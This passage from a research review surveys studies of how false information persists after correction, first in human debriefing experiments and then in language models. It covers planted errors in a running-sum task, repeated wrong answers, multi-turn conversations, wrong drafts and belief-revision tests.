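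Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, found a similar split between memory and belief in a study of fake news about COVID-19. Participants read two fake stories. In the debriefing, they saw each story again, learned it was invented and read accurate information on the topic. A week later, 1,547 of them rated those two stories and two new fake ones. They were more likely to report remembering the events in a debunked story than those in a new one. For a story about coffee protecting people from severe symptoms, the rates were 9.8% and 4.5%. Yet they rated debunked stories as less truthful than new ones, with averages of 18.9 and 22.1 on a 100-point scale.

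The new stories aren't a clean baseline, because the first debriefing seems to have made people more suspicious of fake news in general. In the original study, the average rating for fake stories was about 29. Greene and Murphy had no group that went without a debriefing, since they didn't want to leave people misinformed during the pandemic. Their results show that belief stayed low a week after the debriefing, but not exactly how much the debriefing contributed. One story was harder to correct. After a second debriefing, 21.6% still believed that the developers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a company known for misusing personal data.

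The protection may last for months. *Fool me twice* followed up 630 people six months after a study that used fabricated political news and compared them with 474 new participants. According to Greene and Murphy, those who had taken part in the earlier study and been debriefed were less likely to report a false memory of a story they had already seen.

### What belief ratings can miss

Most of these successes were measured by asking people directly whether they believe the claim, a question the debriefing has often answered for them. A good rating may show only that someone knows the correction. Johnson and Seifert's students, for example, remembered that the closet was empty but still blamed the paint for the fire.

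After a debriefing, someone might rate a false story about a vaccine's side effects as untrue, but still suspect the vaccine a month later when a friend feels ill shortly after getting it.

In the conspiracy studies, the chatbot's false arguments also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that it hadn't discussed. Costello and colleagues measured this right after the first conversation but not after the correction, so they showed a large fall in belief only for the theory that the correction addressed.

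Greene and Murphy also asked what people intended to do. A week after the debriefing, people who had seen the coffee story were slightly less likely than those who hadn't to plan on drinking more coffee, and the other stories made no significant difference. This is encouraging, but the original effects on behavior were small, so the debriefing had little to undo.

### The methods as instructions to a model

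For an error that stays in a model's context window, the best possible result of a correction is something like a nonbelieved memory.

The table turns each debriefing method into an instruction, using the earlier online shop example, in which the model gave the free-shipping threshold as 100 dollars instead of 50.

| Debriefing method | Possible instruction to a model |
|---|---|
| Bare statement of falsity | "Something you wrote about shipping was wrong." |
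| Detailed correction | "You wrote that shipping is free from 100 dollars. The threshold is 50 dollars, so an order of 60 dollars ships free." |
| Replacement explanation | "The customer with the 60-dollar order paid for shipping because the parcel went abroad. The threshold had nothing to do with it." |
| Discrediting the source | "The price list you used was a made-up test file. Ignore everything in it." |
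| Arguing the opposite | "Before you continue, give three reasons why the threshold might not be 100 dollars." |
| Supplied counterarguments | "Here are three pieces of evidence that the threshold is not 100 dollars." |
| Account of the perseverance process | "A wrong figure can affect later steps even after a correction. Check each step for signs of the old threshold." |
| Affirmation | "Before you continue, state that the 100-dollar threshold is false." |

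## Experiments and conversations in which errors go uncorrected

A correction can only undo the effect an error has had. In the formula for residual influence, E − N is the effect of an error that stays in the context uncorrected. This effect is hard to measure because a model's second mistake may result from its first, from the difficulty of the task, or from the longer context. Researchers can separate these causes by writing the mistakes into the context themselves.

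By 2023, researchers were already writing about "snowballing" hallucinations, in which a model makes further false statements to fit its first one, and "incorrectness cascades", in which wrong answers make later wrong answers more likely.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task with very easy steps. The first message gives the model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user sends one word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and writes only the new total. If the user sends "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the right answers are 88 and then 57.

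All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Some decline would occur even if accuracy on each step stayed constant. A model that gets each step right with probability p gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ, so a model that is 99% accurate on each step has less than a 50% chance of getting 69 steps in a row right. But in the experiment, accuracy on each step also fell as the conversation went on.

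Mistakes carried forward from earlier turns do not explain this, because Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that wrote 60 instead of 57 and then added 10 to get 70 got credit for the second step.

That left two possible causes. Models may do worse as the context gets longer, whatever it contains, or their own past mistakes may make new ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To tell these apart, they replaced the model's past answers with ones they had written in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, which serves as the clean-context baseline, a drop in accuracy since turn 1 points to the length of the context. A history with errors is just as long, so any further drop comes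 from the errors.

With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, and accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The effect of length mostly disappeared in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the history filled with errors.

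Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from models' ability to pick up a task from examples in their context. That ability is useful when the examples are right, but a model may also treat a long run of wrong sums as examples and continue the pattern.

If so, self-conditioning differs from the belief perseverance that psychologists studied. The students who read about firefighters kept a particular false belief, while the models in this experiment made new mistakes unrelated to the content of the old ones. Correcting a single wrong total might then help little, because the rest of the pattern would remain.

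### Why thinking helped

Reasoning models, which write out extended thinking before they answer, did much better. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their past answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that training with reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context. The second is that the software removes the model's thinking from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. The thinking the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing older turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, which fits the second explanation.

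If the models never looked back at their old totals, they presumably recounted the words in the user's messages, which nobody had tampered with. Many tasks don't let a model avoid the error this way. An agent halfway through writing a program has to read the code it has already written, including the faulty parts. So thinking may help less when the model has to build on the text that contains the mistake.

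Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit, as Gemma3 models prompted this way still became less accurate as the errors in their history increased. This test is harder to interpret because the researchers also had to plant faulty reasoning to match each wrong total. A correct calculation followed by a wrong total would have introduced a contradiction as well as an error.

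The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read through failures that other researchers had annotated in three tests of agents. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general research questions). These figures are rough, because someone reading the logs can't tell whether an agent that keeps repeating a failed search is copying its earlier attempts or can't come up with anything better.

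### Planting a wrong answer at random

The planted totals in the running-sum task were different mistakes on different steps. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested what happens when the same wrong answer to the same question appears repeatedly and nobody tells the model that it is wrong. In one version, the context showed the model giving a wrong answer in one or more earlier turns, and the user then asked the question again. In another, the user suggested the wrong answer.

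Part of the study tested seven small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with four options each. The researchers chose the planted answer at random from the three wrong options to help separate copying from a model's existing tendencies. A model that repeats its own mistake may not be copying it, since it may have been likely to give the same answer in a new conversation. A randomly chosen error doesn't depend on those tendencies, so if the planted text had no effect, it would match a third of the model's wrong answers by chance, even if the model strongly favored one wrong option. A higher share shows that the text influenced the choice. The random scores in the suicide-note experiments served the same purpose.

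The table shows what share of each model's wrong answers repeated the planted one. It also shows how much the models' answers varied when the researchers asked each of 50 questions 50 times. They measured this as entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 2 if it chooses all four options equally often.

| Model | Repeats after 2 planted errors | After 5 | After 10 | Entropy, nothing planted | Entropy after 10 |
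|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% | 94% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 90% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 65% | 75% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 83% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 90% | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 72% | 77% | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 90% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Nam and colleagues report that after ten repetitions, more than 75% of each of the seven models' wrong choices repeated an error from the context. After two repetitions, not every model had passed 75%, but all were above the one-third expected by chance.

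They also describe the fall in entropy as rising confidence, but it means that the models gave the same answer more consistently, not that they said they were more certain. Entropy also fell when the planted answer was correct, so the models seem to have favored whatever answer was already in the text.

After three planted mistakes, Gemma-2-2B did worse than guessing on GPQA, getting 3.5% of the questions right when choosing at random would get about 25%. How often a model solved a problem on its own was only weakly related to how often it solved the same problem after seeing wrong answers.

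Larger models were also affected. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% when the context showed them giving a wrong answer earlier, and by 39% when the user suggested one. The planted error was usually the model's own most common mistake, so repeating it would not prove that the model had copied it. But the models did much better on the same problems with nothing planted, which shows that the added text lowered their accuracy.

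Some of this deference may be reasonable, since a user who says "I think the answer is 12" has given the model some evidence, though it may be weak. But deference to users can't explain everything. When the researchers asked the three larger models to take sides on controversial claims, 28% of responses switched sides after the opposite view appeared as the model's own earlier answer, but only 18% did when it appeared as the user's view. With neither in the context, fewer than 5% of responses departed from the model's usual side.

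Nam and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. Gemma-2-2B's score on GPQA after three planted mistakes rose from 3.5% to only 4.0% when the training questions contained no planted mistakes, but to 33.8% when they did. So rewarding right answers does not by itself teach a small model to ignore errors in its context. This doesn't rule out training as the reason thinking helped the Qwen3 models, because their training was different and probably much more extensive.

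### When the user reveals the task in pieces

In ordinary use, the model makes the errors itself, often because it answers before the user has given all the details. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One of their problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the details one message at a time.

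Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. A conversation ended when the model being tested gave the right answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. If an answer was wrong, the user just went on to the next detail.

The study covered 15 models and six tasks: writing code, database queries and commands for software tools, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. It ran each of 600 instructions ten times per model and condition, for more than 200,000 conversations. On average, performance was 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came in one. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces at once as a bulleted list.

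Laban and colleagues then asked whether the models had become less able or less reliable. For each instruction, they defined a model's aptitude, or how well it does on a good run, as the 90th percentile of its ten scores. They defined its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction at once, but in only six when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its aptitude stays at 100, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100 because its 10th-percentile score falls to 0.

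Across all models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but their success depended much more on how the particular conversation went. Even with the randomness in word choice at its lowest setting, unreliability was still around 30 points in the two models the researchers tested this way.

This design does not show directly that wrong answers in the context caused the drop, but some of the results suggest it. The models' final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than their answers to complete instructions. Even correct programs were 27% longer, as if the models had added to old drafts instead of starting over. On the code and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. But the researchers did not control when a model answered,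 and the problems that prompted early answers may have differed from the others.

The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the running-sum result if thinking protects models from their own errors in general. One difference is that the old totals in the running-sum task were bare numbers, which are easy to ignore. In these conversations, the reasoning models' responses averaged 33% longer than the other models'. Laban and colleagues found that longer responses tend to contain more assumptions, and they suggest that a model can later confuse its assumptions with what the user asked for.

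### Misunderstood users or bad drafts

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model. They argue that guessing early is sensible for a model trained to be helpful. But if the user sees a wrong guess and adds another detail without objecting, the model may treat this as approval and continue in the wrong direction.

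They express the argument as a formula:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is how well the model does a task once the task is clear, and the second is how well it can tell from the conversation which task the user has in mind. Liu, Zhu and colleagues think that only the second gets worse when the instruction comes in pieces. They think a larger model wouldn't solve this, because it would only get better at guessing what an average user wants.

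To test the idea, they added a "mediator", a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it to the assistant. The table shows average scores on four of the original tasks.

| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

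The mediator recovered more than half of the loss in each model, but this doesn't show that misunderstanding was the cause. The assistant sees only the rewritten request, so the mediator also removes the assistant's earlier wrong answers. One of the rules that the system generated for the mediator is to ignore the AI's responses. The improvement could come from the clearer request, the removal of the errors or both.

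An experiment by Laban and colleagues separates these better. After the usual conversation, the user sent one more message that restated every piece of the instruction. The request was then as complete as the bulleted list, but the model's earlier answers were still in the context. If misunderstanding were the whole problem, models should have done as well as with the list alone.

Scores did not fully recover after the restatement. GPT-4o scored 59.1 with the instruction in pieces, 76.6 after the restatement and 90.9 with only the list. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. The restatement recovered 55% of the loss in GPT-4o and 47% in GPT-4o-mini, but it also gave the models an extra attempt, so these figures may overstate its benefit. The rest of the loss must come from the earlier answers or the greater length of the conversation, which the restatement left in place.

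The intent explanation seems to be about half right for these two models. It also overlaps with the idea that errors in the context cause the problem, because a wrong guess about what the user wants becomes an error in the context once the model bases an answer on it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues could fairly object that even a complete restatement doesn't tell the model that its earlier answers were wrong.

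### Results from newer models

GPT-5.2's score fell by almost half when it received the instruction in pieces, so the problem persisted beyond the models of early 2025. But the size of the drop varies greatly with the task and the model.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the experiment with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They used 750 questions that require combining several facts, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how well the words matched the right answer. When the models answered from memory, the average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0, a drop of 17%. But 2.5 points of that drop came from rewording the question as a list of clues in a single message. Spreading the clues over several messages lowered the score by only another 1.5 points.

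When the models could also draw on documents from a search system, scores fell by 11.7% on average. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. With some search systems, repeating the earlier clues eliminated the loss, whereas a restatement in the earlier study recovered only about half of the loss there.

These drops may be smaller because the tasks differ. A short factual answer gives the model little to build on, while a program or database query gives it a draft to extend. Laban and colleagues had predicted that models would struggle most with tasks in which each new detail changes the whole solution. They saw no real drop when models translated a document a few sentences at a time, a task in which each part can stand alone.

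Errors can also persist in programming conversations. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, a 2026 study of six models, users changed or added requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behavior that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. This shows that errors tend to stay in the code, but not that they cause new ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) addresses that question more directly. It uses the term "context pollution" for models' tendency to rely too much on their earlier responses, and reports that performance on math problems can fall when those responses stay in the context.

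### False notes in a long game

Errors can also build up in a system that runs for a long time and writes its own notes. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes one such system, which the independent developer Joel Zhang built to have Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The context contained the model's recent actions and its current goals. Every 100 turns, the system replaced the record of actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it condensed the summaries.

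False information about the game sometimes got into the goals and summaries, a problem the report calls "context poisoning". This could take a very long time to undo, and the model became fixed on impossible or irrelevant goals. At one point it planned to walk in and out of a house in the hope that a guard blocking its way would move.

In another case, Gemini spent many hours in *Pokémon Blue* looking for an item that isn't in the game. A thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea instead, and Gemini treated the tea as necessary in the original too.

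The tea is a good example of a persistent error but weaker evidence that the context made the error persist. The mistake came from what the model had learned about other versions of the game, so it could have made the same mistake with a clean context. In a second run, the developer told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. It then avoided several errors of this kind, which suggests its prior knowledge was at least partly responsible for them.

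The system's design helps explain why false notes were hard to remove. A summary written from a context that contains an error can repeat the error, and so can the goals that the model sets after reading it, so correcting one copy leaves the others. As a safeguard, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. But the reviewer read the same context as the first instance, and *Gemini 2.5* lists it as one of the sources of the model's fixations.

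Summaries can also omit failed attempts, as happened with the web-browsing agents that rewrote their notes. In *DeLoop* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, got stuck repeating actions in 29.0% of tasks when it kept its full history and in 57.3% when it worked from a rolling summary. So some of Gemini's repeated attempts may have come from gaps in its notes as well as from false information in them.

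## Experiments that tell the model what is wrong

In most of the experiments with planted errors, nobody told the model that anything was wrong, so a model that continued from a bad total may have had no reason to doubt it. Several studies from 2026 either told the model that part of its context was wrong or looked only at cases in which the model had found the error itself. They then measured whether the error still affected the model's work.

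### Solving a problem next to a failed attempt

Cheng and colleagues gave models a problem and a failed attempt at it, then asked for a new solution. When the failed attempt leads a model to make similar errors, they call the effect contextual drag. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition math problems (the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American contests, AIME and HMMT), the science questions of GPQA Diamond, general-knowledge questions, a test of reasoning about code, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. To save money, they tested the three proprietary models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, only on the math problems.

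The failed attempts came from the three open-weight models (models anyone can download) that did best on each task, because low-quality drafts could lower accuracy by themselves. The researchers kept only problems on which those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers, which left, for example, 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 653 of 1,362 puzzles. The prompt asked the model to check the draft step by step, write a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", and then give a full solution, reusing any sound ideas. Each model tried every problem 16 times with no draft, 16 with one wrong draft and 16 with two.

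The table gives average accuracy for a few combinations of model and task that show the range of results.

| Model | Task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | HMMT 2025 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reasoning about code | 89.2% | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | GPQA Diamond | 66.8% | 49.4% | 37.2% |
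| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |

Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points or more. Qwen3-8B gained slightly on the hardest math set, perhaps because wrong drafts by stronger models contained steps it could use.

The evidence for drag in the strongest models is weak. GPT-5's drop on AIME 2025 is based on only 13 problems, and is smaller than if one problem had gone from always right to always wrong. Across the four math sets, GPT-5 lost about 3 points on average with one draft. All 11 models date from 2025, so it is unclear how much drag remains in the best models of late 2026.

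Each model solved the same problems with and without a draft, so the choice of problems can't have created the drop. But it does limit the result to problems that good models sometimes get wrong. The drafts also appeared in the user's message as something to review, and another model had often written them, so the task differs somewhat from a model retracting its own earlier statement. A small model may even be right to give some weight to a stronger model's solution. But GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own attempts, so the use of other models' drafts doesn't fully explain the drop.

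The study did not control for the amount of text, for example by including a draft for an unrelated problem. In Farmanfarmaian's small experiment, unrelated solutions also lowered accuracy.

A larger problem is that the most dramatic result, the fall from 51.9% to 17.5% on AIME 2024, is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong draft does by itself. When the researchers ran the test without asking the model to check the draft, GPT-OSS-20B lost 11 points on average across the four math sets, compared with 33 when it had to check. About two thirds of its loss in math therefore depended on the instruction to check, which was supposed to protect it. Nemotron-32B lost about 14 points either way.

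### Labeling the draft as wrong

Models might do badly with a wrong draft in their context only because they don't notice that it is wrong. To test this, Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to say several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. They tested this prompt on six open-weight models, with one draft each.

The Game of 24 gives the steadiest results because it has the most problems. The table also shows the residual influence R, calculated from wrong answers, which is the share of the original loss that remained when the prompt included the label. The last column is for a separate test, described below, in which the prompt had no label but the model itself rejected the draft.

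| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft with label | Share of loss left | Runs in which the model rejected the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3% | 56.9% | 62.6% | 0.72 | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 0.11 | 79.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5% | 56.7% | 74.1% | 0.24 | 76.0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 75.4% | 46.0% | 69.4% | 0.20 | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% | 0.51 | 70.3% |
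| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 32.9% | 48.9% | 0.63 | 74.7% |

The label helped every model on this task, but none recovered fully. Cheng and colleagues emphasize the loss that remained, though the label often removed more than half of it. On competition math, the label helped the Nemotron models on all four sets, but GPT-OSS-120B did worse with it on all four, falling from 43.8% to 25.0% on AIME 2024. This may be partly because the labeled prompt still told the model to check the draft, an instruction GPT-OSS-120B had trouble with.

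On the general-knowledge questions, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft labeled as wrong than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the questions are multiple choice, so the label rules out one option. With four options, that would raise the accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 33%. The same advantage probably inflates the results on GPQA Diamond, where the Nemotron models and Qwen3-32B recovered about 90% of their loss. A fairer baseline would rule out the same option without showing the model a draft.

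The label also differs from an ordinary correction because it appeared both before and after the draft. The internal states that the model stored for the draft could therefore reflect the label. A correction that comes only after the error can't change the stored states of earlier text, so it might work less well than this label did. Similarly, Wegner and colleagues warned people in advance that their feedback would be false and found that it influenced them anyway.

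### When the model rejects the draft itself

For the other test, Cheng and colleagues reanalyzed only the unlabeled runs in which the model had written the verdict "Incorrect". If drag comes only from unnoticed errors, it should disappear in these runs.

The Nemotron models mostly recovered when they rejected the wrong draft. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B was correct in 93.3% of the runs where it rejected the draft, compared with 83.8% of runs with no draft and 67.5% of all runs with a draft. Much of its loss therefore seems to come from runs in which it accepted the wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B did not recover on the same problems, scoring 51.9% with no draft and 28.5% after rejecting one.

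As Cheng and colleagues point out, these comparisons are biased toward showing recovery. A model is more likely to spot an error in a problem it understands, so the runs that remain are probably ones it would have done well on anyway. So Nemotron-32B's score above its baseline doesn't show that rejecting a draft makes a model better at math.

A loss that survives this selection would normally be strong evidence that the rejected draft still influences the model. For GPT-OSS-20B, however, the instruction to check the draft is again a confound. With the wrong draft in its context, the model scored 41.3% on AIME 2024 without that instruction, but only 28.5% when it was asked to check the draft and rejected it. It also scored higher without the instruction on the other three math sets. Something about the checking itself seems to hurt this model, so its low scores can't all be due to lingering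 influence from the draft.

The Qwen3 models provide better evidence. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B scored 43.3% after rejecting the draft, compared with 55.3% on the same questions with no draft. The instruction to check generally helped this model on GPQA, and ruling out a wrong option should have helped too. So the draft probably still had some influence on the model's answers after the model rejected it.

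*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a similar failure in conversations, where a model can acknowledge a user's clarification and still answer based on the interpretation the user ruled out.

### Is it wrong to resemble a wrong draft?

Lower accuracy doesn't show how a draft affects the next attempt, but this is easier to study in the Game of 24, where every solution has a simple structure. The player combines four whole numbers into 24 with the four basic operations, using each number once. A solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels a node.

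Suppose the numbers are 1, 4, 6 and 8, and the wrong draft is (8 − 4) × 6 + 1, which makes 25. The solution (8 − 4) × 6 × 1 makes 24 and differs from the draft only in its last operation, so the distance is 1. Another solution, 8 × (6 − 4 + 1), is five changes away from the draft.

Cheng and colleagues measured how far models' solutions were from a wrong draft. Models that had seen the draft wrote solutions closer to it than models that hadn't. This remained true when the prompt labeled the draft as wrong and when the researchers removed the permission to reuse sound ideas. It was generally also true when the model had rejected the draft.

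They interpret this as a distortion of the model's reasoning. But in the invented example, staying close to the draft is the quickest way to the right answer. Someone who misses 24 by one should probably try a small change first. So resemblance alone doesn't show harm, and Cheng and colleagues agree that the distance doesn't measure performance. After rejecting the draft, most models came within a few points of their usual accuracy on this puzzle, even though their solutions generally still resembled the draft. To separate sensible reuse from harm, researchers could measure the distance only in wrong answers and check whether those answers repeat the draft's mistake.

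### Why thinking removed one effect and not the other

The contextual drag study tested only reasoning models. Yet in the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, thinking protected the Qwen3 models from the effects of their earlier wrong totals. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in how easily a model can complete them without relying on the error.

In the running sum, a model could ignore the old totals and redo the easy additions. The wrong draft solutions to competition problems each contained a page of plausible reasoning, which the model was told to read closely. The problems were hard enough that the model might have failed even without a wrong draft. Thinking lets a model work out an answer again, but that helps only if it can do so reliably.

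The experiments also measured different effects. Self-conditioning comes from a context full of old errors, while contextual drag is a pull toward one particular failed attempt. A model could stop copying a pattern of careless answers and still follow the flawed reasoning in a single bad draft.

### Replacing one piece of evidence

A wrong draft mixes good steps with bad ones, so it is hard to say exactly what a model should keep. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with BeliefTrack, a test in which software can calculate the right response to every correction. In one of its two games, the model gets a list of possible rules for sequences of three numbers. At each turn, it learns whether a sequence fits the hidden rule and must list all the rules that are still possible. In the other game, it does the same with possible faults in an electrical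 circuit, using instrument readings.

Suppose three rules are possible: the numbers rise, their sum is above 10, or the largest and smallest differ by at most 5. The model is told that 1, 7, 9 does not fit the hidden rule. These numbers rise and add up to 17, so only the third rule is left. The model is then told that the record was wrong and 1, 7, 9 does fit. The third rule is now impossible, because 1 and 9 differ by 8, and the other two are possible again. The model must undo what it concluded from the old record as well as accept the new one.

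BeliefTrack measures three kinds of failure. A model fails to update if its list is wrong after a correction. It fails to hold if its list is wrong after new evidence that changes nothing. It fails to isolate if it gives the right list normally but a wrong one when the conversation also contains irrelevant remarks, such as someone claiming to be certain that a wrong rule is right.

The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model. The researchers also tried a prompt with detailed instructions and two versions of the model they had trained with reinforcement learning, one on each game.

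| Game and failure | Original model | With prompt | Trained on the same game | Trained on the other game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, hold | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Rules, update | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Rules, isolate | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Circuits, hold | 43.2% | 47.4% | 12.1% | 20.0% |
| Circuits, update | 62.7% | 63.5% | 15.9% | 21.4% |
| Circuits, isolate | 95.4% | 81.4% | 16.3% | 34.9% |

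These rates overstate how often a single run fails, because the researchers ran each test three times and counted it as failed if any run went wrong. If a single run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the test fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. A 60% failure rate would then mean that a single run fails about 26% of the time. Runs of the same test tend to fail together, so the single-run rate is between 26% and 60%. Stronger models also made mistakes. GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 20.0% in a pilot with 135 examples containing irrelevant remarks.

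Some failures to update have causes other than the old evidence. The model also failed to maintain its list in over 40% of tests with no correction, so the games must be difficult for it in general. BeliefTrack has no clean-context baseline in which the corrected record appears from the start, so the size of the old evidence's residual influence is unknown.

Some results do suggest that the old record matters. Models failed more often when more turns separated the bad evidence from its correction. Johnson and Seifert found no such difference in people who read about the warehouse fire. Xu and colleagues also stopped the conversation at various points and asked the model to rank all the candidates. Candidates that a correction had made possible again often stayed near the bottom. Sometimes the model ranked a correct candidate first but left it out of its list.

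The prompt told the model to remove corrected evidence, recheck every candidate and restore any that the old evidence had excluded. It also said that invalid information must no longer influence the model's judgment. The prompt did not reduce Qwen3.5-9B's failures to update and may have increased them. The older Qwen2.5-7B improved a little, with its failure rate in the rules game falling from 98.0% to 80.0%.

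Training worked much better. The reward was the overlap between the model's list and the correct one, which is the number of candidates on both lists divided by the number on either. If two rules are possible and the model lists those two plus a third, the reward is 2/3. This worked better than rewarding only perfect lists, probably because nearly correct lists also got some reward. The test rules and faults did not appear in training, and training on one game also helped with the other. This suggests the models learned something about handling evidence, at least in games with fixed lists of candidates. Their scores on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic barely changed.

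The researchers then tried to get the same benefit without retraining, using a technique called steering. They took cases that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, calculated the average difference between the two models' internal states just before the answer, and added it to the original model's state. This reduced failures to update by 92.3% in the rules game but by only 23.5% in the circuit game. The circuit game result is more informative, because the researchers chose the settings using the same rules-game examples that produced the 92.3% figure and used the circuit game only to test whether those settings carried over.

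### Recognizing counterevidence without changing the answer

A model can fail to revise a conclusion because it misunderstands the new information or because it understands it but doesn't act on it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tried to tell these apart by asking two questions after each new fact. Their test uses general rules with exceptions, written in invented words so that models can't rely on what they know about the world. For instance, a model might read that kitylus are normally deraw and that Atool is a kitylu, and conclude that Atool is deraw. Then it reads that Atool is an exception. The researchers ask it whether Atool is deraw, and whether the new fact strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect.

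GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the claim, but answered the main question correctly in only 20.3% of these cases. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Both models seemed to identify the evidence against their answer without changing the answer.

The mismatch may come partly from wording, since in ordinary English a fact can weaken a claim without refuting it. The models' understanding was also fragile. When the researchers asked about the new fact's effect first, Gemma-4-31B labeled only 26.4% of the defeating facts correctly, down from 97.0%.

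Sadhu and colleagues describe the overall pattern as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for one's view more readily than evidence against it. For cases where the model had previously answered yes, they measured this bias as accuracy after supporting facts minus accuracy after defeating facts. GPT-5.1 had a gap of 94 points and revised its answer correctly 3.5% of the time. But a model that answered yes to everything would have a gap of 100 points, so the measure can't distinguish bias toward an earlier belief from a habit of repeating an answer.

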